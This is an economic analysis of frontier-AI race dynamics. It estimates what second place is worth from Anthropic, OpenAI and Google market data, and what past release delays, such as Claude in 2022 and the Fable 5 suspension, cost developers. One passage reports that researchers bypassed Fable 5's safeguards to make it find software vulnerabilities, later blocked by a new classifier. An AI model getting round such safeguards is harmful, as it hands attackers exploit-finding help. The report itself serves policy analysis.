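When S is high, a firm loses little by delaying for safety, as long as the number of rivals and the amount of safety research stay the same, but both might change. Suppose it costs 20 to enter a race in which one firm will receive 100 and each of the others S. With N equally able firms, each expects to receive S + (100 − S)/N. Five firms can enter before the next would expect to lose money if S is zero, and nine can if S is 10. The effect would be smaller if each additional loser reduced what the other losers received.

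More entrants could undo the benefit of a higher S. In Gan's model, doubling the payoff ratio from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the racing hurdle for three laboratories from 8.3 to 4.5 per cent a month. If the prize and each laboratory's stake stay fixed, the same formula gives a hurdle of 5.5 per cent for four laboratories, 6.3 for five and 8.3 for nine, which cancels the reduction. These figures assume that additional laboratories divide a given hazard among themselves, and Gan chooses the number of laboratories instead of deriving it from the payoffs. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues rule out a third firm. A higher S could plausibly attract more AI developers, but none of these models demonstrates that it would.

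The effect on safety research depends on why S is high. If followers do well because they can copy everything, they can copy safety methods too. Suppose a safety technique costs 10 to develop and is worth 6 to each of three laboratories. Together they would gain 18, but none would pay for it alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such spillovers, together with high upfront costs, probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied, but it doesn't measure the shortfall. Doraszelski's model shows this mechanism for research in general, where the researcher doesn't care whether a rival's product is safe. But an AI developer that shares the risk of catastrophe has some reason to want its safety methods copied.

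When rivals can copy capability research, the effect may be the opposite. Gan models an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger they all share, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent. Gan warns that real releases come late, leave some research private, and can also be used by foreign rivals. Safety research is fixed at 5 per cent of computing power throughout, so the model doesn't test whether laboratories would cut it if others could copy it.

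In these models, a high S can cause waiting that has nothing to do with safety. The firms in Billette de Villemeur and colleagues' model wait for a larger market or for a rival to go first, and those in Doraszelski's model do less research because they hope to benefit from someone else's. Neither kind of waiting makes the eventual product less dangerous. In Gan's model, a slower race would be more dangerous if safety knowledge did not keep growing in the meantime.

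## Market share and first-mover advantage in frontier AI

The companies racing to build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, already sell competing products to the same customers, so their sales give a rough estimate of what second place is worth in the present market. Sales figures can't establish what it would be worth after a future breakthrough.

A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain that comes from being early, rather than from having a better product, more money or wider distribution. Suppose laboratory A releases a product before laboratory B, and they earn 60 and 40. If both had released on the same day, A would have earned 55 and B 45, because A's product is better. If B had gone first, each would have earned 50. A would therefore earn 10 less by going second, and its payoff ratio, S/F, is 50/60, or 0.83. Dividing B's sales by A's gives only 0.67, because B also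 has the worse product. Comparing two companies' sales is therefore only a rough way to measure the payoff ratio.

A company can be early in entering a market, as OpenAI was when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, or early in reaching each new level of capability. A laboratory that postpones a new model for safety work has already entered the market and has customers, but it risks selling an older product than its rivals do for a time.

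### Pioneers in other industries

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the standard framework in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). Pioneers can gain from a lead in technology, securing scarce assets first, and buyers' reluctance to switch. Followers can gain by copying cheaply, waiting until demand is clearer, and adopting new technology that established firms are slow to take up.

Early studies found that pioneers held larger market shares than later entrants. William Robinson and Claes Fornell found in 1985 that pioneers in established consumer-goods markets held about 29 per cent of sales on average and early followers about 17 per cent, or 59 per cent as much. Glen Urban and colleagues estimated in 1986 that a second brand with equally good positioning and as much advertising would sell 71 per cent as much as the first.

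Earlier studies of first-mover advantage mostly left out pioneers that had failed. *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, used reports written at the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and pioneers' average market share was about 10 per cent. The companies that led each market early in its growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer and held about 28 per cent. Golder and Tellis chose these early leaders for their success, so a typical late entrant would have done worse. Still, the pioneer often did not end up with the most sales.

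### Business customers

OpenAI has also lost a lead to a later entrant. Ramp, an American corporate card and expense software company, publishes a monthly index of the AI suppliers its customers pay. Anthropic released its Claude chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT, but less than 1 per cent of the firms in the index were paying for it in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in the index in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The table adds later figures from Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, and Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

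| Month in 2026 | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI | OpenAI's figure divided by Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 0.94 |
| May | 41% | 39% | 0.95 |
| July | almost 44% | about 40% | 0.91 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 0.91 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 0.91 |

Both companies' figures rose by nearly seven points between April and May. Ramp may have changed how it compiles the index, so the ratio between the two figures is more reliable than the change in either one.

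The index measures adoption, which *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) defines as any payment for an AI product during the month. A firm that pays both Anthropic and OpenAI counts once for each, so adoption shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. In October, 56.8 per cent of firms paid for some AI product. Of those firms, 79 per cent paid Anthropic and 71 per cent paid OpenAI, so at least half paid both.

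Buying from two suppliers has become more common. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian reports that 16 per cent of all firms in the index paid both companies early in 2026, up from 8 per cent a year before. By October the figure was at least 28.6 per cent, since the two companies' shares add up to 85.4 per cent and only 56.8 per cent of firms bought any AI. Kharazian had suggested that firms might want different models for different teams, or might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. If most firms were settling on one, the overlap should have shrunk by now, though a change in Ramp's method could account for some of the growth.

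In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin also found that many applications used several models at once. His data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever AI model they select. New models gained users quickly and their use levelled off within weeks, but some took those users from rivals while others mostly attracted new demand. A late release can therefore earn money without taking customers from the leader.

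Adoption is a poor measure of which AI company earns the most, because a firm with a single $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. According to Kharazian's figures, 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A typical firm in that top 1 per cent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32.

Spending and adoption also moved differently in the autumn. Kitson reported in August that OpenAI was again growing faster than Anthropic. In October, Ramp's customers spent 2.1 per cent more on OpenAI's tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) than in September, and 0.5 per cent more on Anthropic's. But Anthropic's adoption rose by 1.1 points that month, while OpenAI's stayed flat.

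Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, which buy more AI than most. Kitson notes that the index misses large corporations that manage their expenses through other companies, such as American Express. Marshall adds that it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and that big companies often buy AI through negotiated contracts or cloud providers.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures measures spending instead. According to its *2026* (2026), Anthropic received 55 per cent of what companies spent on direct access to AI models for use in their own software, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 per cent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9. On these figures, the runner-up earns 0.56 times as much as the leader and third place 0.16 times. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures need checking against the companies' own accounts.

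### Revenue, profit and valuation

Anthropic published such accounts in October 2026, in its IPO prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that revenue for the first half of the year was about 13.5 times the $1.2 billion of a year earlier. An amended filing reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, including $17 billion in the third quarter, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Companies are legally liable for false statements in these filings, although the quarterly figures are usually unaudited.

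OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the company's third-quarter revenue figure to an unnamed person, so the figure is less reliable than Anthropic's. If it is accurate, OpenAI's revenue was 59% of Anthropic's.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue within a year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue had grown 2.6-fold from a year earlier, which implies about $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's filings imply about $1.3 billion for the same quarter, a third as much.

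Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales. Counting both the same way would bring OpenAI closer to Anthropic, but nobody has published the figures needed to do it.

OpenAI earns about half of its revenue from businesses, which came to $5 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic*, an analysis of that company's filings by the research firm Sacra, shows that customers who spend at least $100,000 a year supply 74 per cent of its revenue. Usage charges, as opposed to subscriptions, supply 79 per cent. OpenAI's business revenue is roughly 0.4 times Anthropic's if businesses supply about three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue, and about 0.3 times if they supply nearly all of it. OpenAI's business revenue had doubled in a single quarter, so the ratio was rising fast.

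Revenue shares don't measure profit either. In the third quarter, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of accounting charges on financing agreements. Measured by current profit, S would be negative, but both companies are spending heavily in the hope of later profits, so one quarter's loss is a poor guide to its value.

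Investors' valuations take future profits into account. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its first sale of shares. Nobody yet knows who will win, so each valuation is an estimate of S + p(F − S), where F and S are the payoffs for first and second place and p is the company's chance of winning. The ratio of the two valuations, 0.89, therefore doesn't measure how much second place is worth relative to first. Two companies with equal chances in a winner-take-all race would have equal valuations, even though the loser would get nothing.

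### Coding tools and agent platforms

Most business spending on AI pays for software development. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Menlo puts the market for coding tools at $34 billion. Sales of coding agents made by the laboratories, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Sales of other companies' tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, but their share of the market fell.

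Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub released Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, in 2021. Companies founded around AI now take 96 per cent of coding revenue, by Menlo's count. If Menlo classes Microsoft with the older software companies, as seems likely, Copilot has at most 4 per cent of the market it opened.

Claude Code had a head start of only about two months. Sacra reports that Anthropic launched it in February 2025 and that OpenAI followed with its first Codex tools in April and May. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Menlo surveyed 495 American business decision-makers that November and put Anthropic's share of the coding category at 54 per cent. The runner-up therefore had at most 46 per cent, or about 0.85 times Anthropic's share. The survey predates OpenAI's recovery in 2026, so it is a weak guide to the market now.

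Agent platforms, the software in which companies build and control AI agents, might be better at keeping customers. Marshall describes an August survey of 169 organisations with at least 100 employees, which VentureBeat published in September. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's platform, 69 per cent called it their main one, compared with 38 per cent of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Among all the organisations that named a main platform, 33 per cent chose OpenAI's, 24 per cent Google's and 11 per cent Anthropic's. Google, in second place, was chosen by 0.74 times as many organisations as OpenAI, the leader.

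However, this ranking changes between surveys. Microsoft led in spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies are unlikely to rebuild their systems every month, so much of this movement probably comes from changes in who answered. The respondents volunteered, and most came from medium-sized companies outside the technology industry, almost the opposite of Ramp's customers.

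### Consumers

ChatGPT has kept its lead among consumers since 2022. According to Sacra, it had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, while Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users. The monthly figure includes people who open Gemini only once a month, so the two are not directly comparable. If both figures are just above a billion and 50% to 75% of Gemini's monthly users open it in a given week, Gemini has about half to three-quarters as many weekly users as ChatGPT.

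Gemini's growth owes much to Google's ability to put it in front of people who already use Google Search, Chrome or an Android phone. Gemini's success therefore does not show that any late chatbot could do as well.

OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and earned about $5 billion from consumers in the third quarter. Google's income from Gemini subscriptions is unknown. Subscriptions supplied 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over nine months. If that share held in the third quarter, they brought in about $3.6 billion, or 0.7 times OpenAI's consumer revenue. This is an upper limit on Anthropic's consumer revenue because it includes seats that companies buy for their staff. If consumers supply half of it, the ratio is about 0.35.

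### Which advantages of being early apply to AI

Switching costs are the most obvious reason an early lead might last. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-period model in which a company builds a product on one developer's foundation model and may later switch to a newcomer's. Experience with the first foundation model makes it cheaper to adapt again. The first developer also decides how much technical information to publish, and publishing more makes both its own model and the newcomer's easier to use.

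When a customer's experience with the first developer's model matters little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the newcomer win all of the customer's later business. When experience matters more, the first developer keeps that business by publishing less. When it matters a great deal, the first developer also charges a low fee at first to help the customer build experience. If the customer can take that experience to another model, the first developer finds it harder to keep the customer.

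Xu and colleagues do not measure how strong this learning is, but most of the evidence suggests it is weak. In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian calls the cost of switching between models minimal. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

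Contracts do not seem to commit customers for long. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. Companies may leave some short contracts out of this figure, so the true commitment could be larger. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. They could have been loyal to Anthropic, or they could have increased their purchases from several suppliers at once, because AI spending was growing so quickly.

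Lock-in seems most likely to develop in the control software for agents. Moving an agent system to another supplier may mean rebuilding its permissions, tools and error handling. In Marshall's survey, 28 per cent of buyers said their main concern about leaving control to a model developer was inflexibility across models and tools, and another 16 per cent named lock-in. The most popular plan, chosen by a third, was to combine a developer's control software with outside tools.

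Habit and brand protect a first mover better among consumers than among businesses. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) claims that ChatGPT's popularity creates a flywheel that speeds up the adoption of AI at work. That may well be true, but OpenAI did not get most of the benefit. In the year to April 2026, its adoption among Ramp's customers grew by only 0.3 per cent, while Anthropic's quadrupled.

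User data could also favour an early company if the data improve its model and the better model attracts more users. OpenAI has had far more users than Anthropic from the start, but this did not stop business customers from choosing Claude. Collecting data can also drive customers away. Kitson reports that Anthropic was criticised for keeping data from its expensive Fable model for 30 days, and that Kharazian thought strict data-storage terms had limited the model's adoption.

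Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so whichever company is currently large can spread that cost over more sales. But OpenAI, which entered first, now has lower revenue than Anthropic, and Google and SpaceX can fund AI from their other businesses. The share of Ramp's customers using SpaceX's AI unit rose from about 4 to 6.3 per cent in October, the fastest growth of any supplier that month.

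Scarce inputs are a stronger reason to move early. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, including at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A developer that reserves computing power early can leave less for its rivals, and one that reserves too little pays more later. Anthropic attributed the fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. But the advantage goes to the company that can afford large contracts, which may not be the one that released the first product.

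Differences in quality and price explain the recent changes better than the order of entry does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, price cuts and better agents. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* says Anthropic resisted discounts, which gave OpenAI an opportunity. Average prices in Ramp's data fell by 21 per cent in one month.

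Low prices give a follower only a limited advantage. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic to inexpensive Chinese models, although Matt Rogers, who runs the household-technology company Mill, called customers' switching to cheaper models an "existential" risk in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By Menlo's figures, open-weight models account for 19 per cent of use but only 4 per cent of spending. Each unit of use earns less than a fifth as much as with other models, so a follower that competes mainly on price can have many users but little income.

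Tan set the second-place payoff near zero because AI could speed up its own development. Such self-improvement has not yet determined which company leads the market, but it could make a future lead permanent. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan based on self-improvement, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believed this warning would expect a low payoff ratio in the future, however easily customers switch today.

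### A rough payoff ratio for each segment

To turn present sales into a payoff ratio, one has to assume how long a lead lasts. Suppose that the leader earns 1 a year and the runner-up ρ. The lead lasts L years out of five, and after that each company is equally likely to be ahead. Ignoring growth and discounting, the payoffs are

F = L + (5 − L)(1 + ρ)/2 and S = Lρ + (5 − L)(1 + ρ)/2.

If ρ is 0.5 and the lead lasts all five years, the payoff ratio is 0.5. If the lead lasts only one year, the ratio rises to 0.88, because the companies have equal prospects for the other four years. Faster growth would raise this ratio, since the later years would count for more.

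For business customers, ρ is 0.3 to 0.4 based on the companies' accounts and nearly 0.6 based on Menlo's spending figures. It is 0.91 based on adoption, but that measure doesn't account for how much each customer spends. Anthropic overtook OpenAI within a year and OpenAI then began to recover, so a lead of one to three years seems plausible. For coding tools, the same range of ρ is a reasonable guess because coding makes up most of business spending. The length of a lead is more uncertain there because recent shares by company are not available. For consumers, ρ is about 0.35 to 0.7, and ChatGPT has been in front for four years, which suggests a lead of three to five years.

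| Segment | Runner-up's sales relative to the leader's (ρ) | Length of lead | Rough payoff ratio (S/F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1 to 3 years | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Coding tools | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1 to 5 years | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Consumers | 0.35 to 0.7 | 3 to 5 years | 0.35 to 0.8 |

These ratios apply to a close second. In Menlo's figures, third place earns only 0.16 times as much as first, and the payoff ratio would also be 0.16 if the lead lasted. The table omits companies that have dropped out, so it overstates how well followers do, just as the early studies overstated how well pioneers did.

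Development costs lower the ratio of S to F further without changing what a company loses by coming second. Suppose F is 100 and S is 70 before these costs, and a company must spend 40 on development in either case. It is left with 60 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. The gap is still 30, but the ratio falls from 0.7 to 0.5. For a company level with its rival, with the contest sensitivity of 0.075 used earlier, the reduction in hazard needed to justify another month of safety work rises from about 0.7 to 1.25 per cent.

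## What past delays cost AI developers

Current sales show how much less a runner-up earns than the leader, but not how much of the difference comes from being late. AI developers have held back finished models several times, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a government intervened. How those developers fared afterward is a more direct test of the effect of being late.

A developer can be late because it keeps a working model from customers (a release delay) or because it slows or stops work on the next model (a development delay). A release delay costs sales immediately, though researchers can carry on and may even use the unreleased model in their own work. A development delay costs little at first because the current product stays on sale, but the loss comes months later, when the next model is late.

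The release date matters most if the prize is a share of today's market. In Tan's model, the prize instead goes to whoever first builds AI that speeds up its own development, so a release delay matters only indirectly, through lost revenue, lost user data or staff who leave. This second kind of prize may be getting closer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a new passage in Anthropic's prospectus in which the company says it "may imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. A month of stopped development could then set a developer back far more than a month of withheld sales.

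The four delays described here were all release delays. Amodei's proposal to slow model improvement would delay development instead, and no leading developer has yet done that on its own for long enough to show how much the developer loses.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. Time magazine later reported that the company wanted more safety testing and feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by a widely cited estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023. If Anthropic could have released Claude in mid-August 2022, the seven-month delay turned a lead of three and a half months over ChatGPT into a lag of about the same length.

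ChatGPT has led among consumers ever since. Anthropic started far behind OpenAI among businesses but overtook it in 2026. Any loss the delay caused Anthropic among businesses was therefore temporary, but the loss among consumers may be permanent.

An earlier Claude might well not have matched ChatGPT's success. Meta released a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022, and few people remember it. Anthropic was a year-old research company with no consumer product, and it might have struggled to pay for the computing power needed to serve tens of millions of free users. OpenAI would probably also have reacted. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because its executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. If Claude had appeared in August, ChatGPT might have followed in September, and Anthropic's lead would have been weeks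 instead of months.

Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up substantial parts of its commercial lead, and this episode fits that statement better than any other. But the statement rests on his judgement of what would have happened otherwise, and he heads the company that gets credit for the sacrifice.

### Google before ChatGPT

Google waited much longer. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, but withheld a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and let the public try only narrow versions of it. After ChatGPT appeared, executives told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up because people rely on it for correct answers. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, 22 months after announcing LaMDA but less than four months after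 ChatGPT's release.

Google kept building larger models throughout, so this too was a release delay. But the company lost some of its researchers over it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Meena and LaMDA, left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI after Google declined to release their work. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring them back. That is one of the few dollar figures available for a consequence of holding back a model, though the payment also covered technology the two had developed since leaving.

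Google's most visible loss came after it stopped delaying its chatbot. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake, to the impression that Google was behind, or to the threat that chatbots posed to its search business. Only a loss caused by the impression that Google was behind would count as a cost of delay, and a loss caused by the mistake would be closer to a cost of haste.

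Google's Gemini app has since become the main rival to ChatGPT among consumers. This shows that a company with Google's money, in-house chips and billions of existing users can recover from a late release. It is weak evidence about whether a laboratory that depends on its next model for income could do the same.

Safety may also have been only part of the reason for waiting. Google earned most of its money from the advertisements beside search results, and people have less reason to click on those when a chatbot answers their questions directly. A company in that position has a commercial motive to delay and loses less by delaying than a newcomer would, as long as nobody else releases first.

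### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In the best-documented case, the developer did not choose the delay. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Older Claude models stayed available, Kahn reported at the time in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

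The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

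The withdrawal is hard to see in Ramp's index of American businesses. Ramp found that 42.4 per cent of them paid Anthropic in June, 1.4 points more than in May, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Anthropic gained another 1.1 points in July and OpenAI gained 0.23. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports August gains of 0.34 points for Anthropic and 0.09 for OpenAI. Anthropic's growth was slowing, but OpenAI, its main rival, did not pick up the difference.

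The June figure alone is a poor test. The index counts any payment during a month, so a firm that paid Anthropic on June 5 and left on June 13 counted as a June customer. The July figure is more informative because a wave of departures would have shown up in it.

*Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the company's growth slowed in June, largely because of the limits on Fable, but had since rebounded. Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost, but the amount can be roughly estimated. In the month after its return, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4 per cent of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day in the second quarter and $184 million a day in the third. If Fable had earned the same share during the 19 days, and if none of that money went to other Claude models instead, Anthropic lost between about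 $275 million and $400 million, or 2 to 4 per cent of its second-quarter revenue.

The true figure could well be lower, because many customers presumably went back to Opus 4.8, which they had used the week before. It could be higher if Fable would have sold better without the interruption. Ramp's token data also overrepresent technology firms, and Anthropic earns money from subscriptions as well as tokens.

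Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and by 47 per cent in the third. If the withdrawal caused this slowdown, the loss was much larger. But all except the last day of the withdrawal fell in the second quarter, when growth was fastest, so it could explain the slowdown only if it drove customers away after the model came back.

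Other explanations for the slowdown are easier to support. Growth of 144 per cent a quarter would multiply revenue 35-fold in a year, so it was bound to slow. By Nolan's account of the filing, price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52 per cent. Ramp points to engineers' August holidays and to companies making cheaper models the default for their staff. The weaker run of models that Mowshowitz described came in the same quarter. Anthropic was also buying expensive computing at short notice, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had lost many customers.

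Fable 5 sold poorly after its return. In July, businesses spent about three-quarters as much on it as on OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp attributes this to Fable's price of about $10 per million tokens, twice Sol's price. Anthropic's own Opus 5, released in late July at a lower price, soon overtook Fable in business spending.

The withdrawal may have contributed for longer than 19 days, because Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, which is what most business customers buy its models for. But a customer who gave up on Fable for that reason would have left even if Anthropic had added the classifier without interrupting service for a day. Similarly, the rules on storing Fable users' data may have put customers off for months, but they count as a cost of the withdrawal only if Anthropic could otherwise have avoided them.

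### What people feared in June

The outcome was mild partly because the ban lasted only 19 days, but nobody knew its length in advance. Shortly after the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that Fable 5 was as likely to return after July 22 as before it, with an 80 per cent range that ran to the end of January 2027. Customers who must choose a supplier during a suspension have to guess how long it will last, so a developer should lose fewer of them in a 19-day suspension if everyone expects that length than if it might last seven months. A developer planning a safety delay could therefore keep more customers by announcing a credible return date.

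The same forecast shows how other news can hide such a cost in a median estimate. The forecaster raised the median for Anthropic's market value 90 days after its initial public offering from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion because investors had just paid a high price for SpaceX. But the ban, which deprived Anthropic of its best model, lowered the pessimistic estimate from $750 billion to $627 billion.

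Fortune (2026) raised the longer-term worry that foreign customers might gradually switch to models made in their own countries. Ramp's index covers American businesses, so it would not capture this. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists lost revenue and harm to its reputation among the risks of government action. Companies have legal reasons to list every harm they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that customers abroad have left.

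### GPT-5.6 and a shared delay

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 soon afterwards at the government's request. OpenAI released the model more widely in July. The length of this delay is less certain than that of the Fable withdrawal, because it depends on when OpenAI would have released the model to everyone without the request.

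The launch of GPT-5.6 went well. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen by 35 per cent in the quarter to date, to more than $40 billion, after a sluggish start to the year. If GPT-5.6 caused the whole increase, roughly $10 billion a year, each week of delay postponed about $200 million of sales. This is an upper limit, because price cuts and better agents also raised revenue and new customers take time to arrive.

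OpenAI's sales were strong after the delay, but it might have grown even faster with an earlier launch, particularly if it had reached customers while Fable 5 was off the market. It may have missed that opportunity because of the government's request. Both leading companies had their newest models held up in the same summer, so neither could take much advantage of the other's absence. Their experience is closer to a coordinated pause than to one company stopping while its rival races on. The race models predict only a small loss of position from a coordinated pause.

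### A company that started late

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and released its first chatbot, Grok, that November, about eleven months after ChatGPT and eight after Claude. xAI had no finished model to hold back, so it wasn't late because of safety. SpaceX has since absorbed the company.

In October 2026, about a seventh as many businesses in Ramp's index paid for xAI's products as for Anthropic's. xAI entered the market eight months after Anthropic, but that delay probably doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic's own adoption rose sharply long after its entry. VentureBeat reported a fourfold rise in the year to April 2026, which implies that only about 8.6 per cent of firms were paying Anthropic at the start of that year, when Claude had already been on sale for 25 months. Kharazian thinks xAI could follow Anthropic's path, with a coding tool first and then a popular general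 agent, and expects a three-way race.

The main change that year was in the product, above all Claude Code. By the same reasoning, xAI's small share is probably due more to what it sold to businesses than to when it began. Its recent growth is due in large part to what Kharazian calls an immense advantage in computing power, which few late starters have. Inflection AI, whose chatbot appeared in May 2023, lost most of its staff to Microsoft within a year, so a comparison based on xAI alone understates the harm of starting late.

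### The 2022 delay in the formula

The first Claude is the best case for the earlier formula, which multiplies the fall in the chance of winning by the payoff gap to get the expected loss, because Anthropic delayed its release voluntarily for safety and the delay changed the order of arrival. Suppose Anthropic would have led OpenAI by 3.5 months without the delay and trailed by 3.5 months with it. Let first place among consumers be worth 100 and second place between 35 and 80, the range that present sales suggest. For the contest sensitivity κ, take Gan's main value of 0.075 per month and the value of about 0.01 implied by Gan's less dangerous scenario.

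| Contest sensitivity (κ) | Chance of winning without and with the delay | Expected loss if S = 80 | Expected loss if S = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.9% and 49.1% | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.075 | 56.5% and 43.5% | 2.6 | 8.5 |

The largest estimate is 24 times the smallest. Historical dates give one of the inputs, the actual lag, and sales figures narrow the range of possible values for the payoff gap. No one can observe the chance that Anthropic would have won without the delay, because the delay happened.

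ChatGPT's win in the consumer market does not settle the matter either. In the bottom row, it would have won 43.5 per cent of the time even if Claude had come first. There has been only one race, and a researcher would need more than 200 with the delay and as many without it to tell a 56.5 per cent chance from a 43.5 per cent chance by the usual statistical standards.

The formula also treats the rival's release date as fixed. If OpenAI would have responded to an August release by releasing in September, Anthropic's lead would have been about one month. In that case, with κ at 0.075, the delay lowered Anthropic's chance of winning by 8 percentage points instead of 13.

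### Data that would measure the cost

A company is more likely to choose to delay a release when it expects to lose little by waiting. Google had a search business to protect, and Anthropic in 2022 had hardly any sales to lose. If such delays cost little, the same might not be true for a company that could lose more. The Fable withdrawal avoids this problem because the government picked the date. But it began three days after the launch, too soon for anyone to know how much customers would normally have used the model.

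The figures companies publish were not designed to show how many customers leave. Anthropic reports more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. A customer that spent that much in the first few months of the year and left in June would still have been in the September count. The ninefold rise in existing customers' spending could also mask departures. If ten customers each spent $1 million, then one left and the other nine increased their spending to $10 million each, the total would still rise ninefold.

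Customer counts are also a weak measure because a firm that pays both companies can move most of its work from Anthropic to OpenAI and still be a customer of both. Marshall makes a related distinction between companies that use a developer's platform and companies that build on it. A delay might do its lasting damage among those that build on it, if they design their next systems around a rival's model while still paying their old supplier for the current ones.

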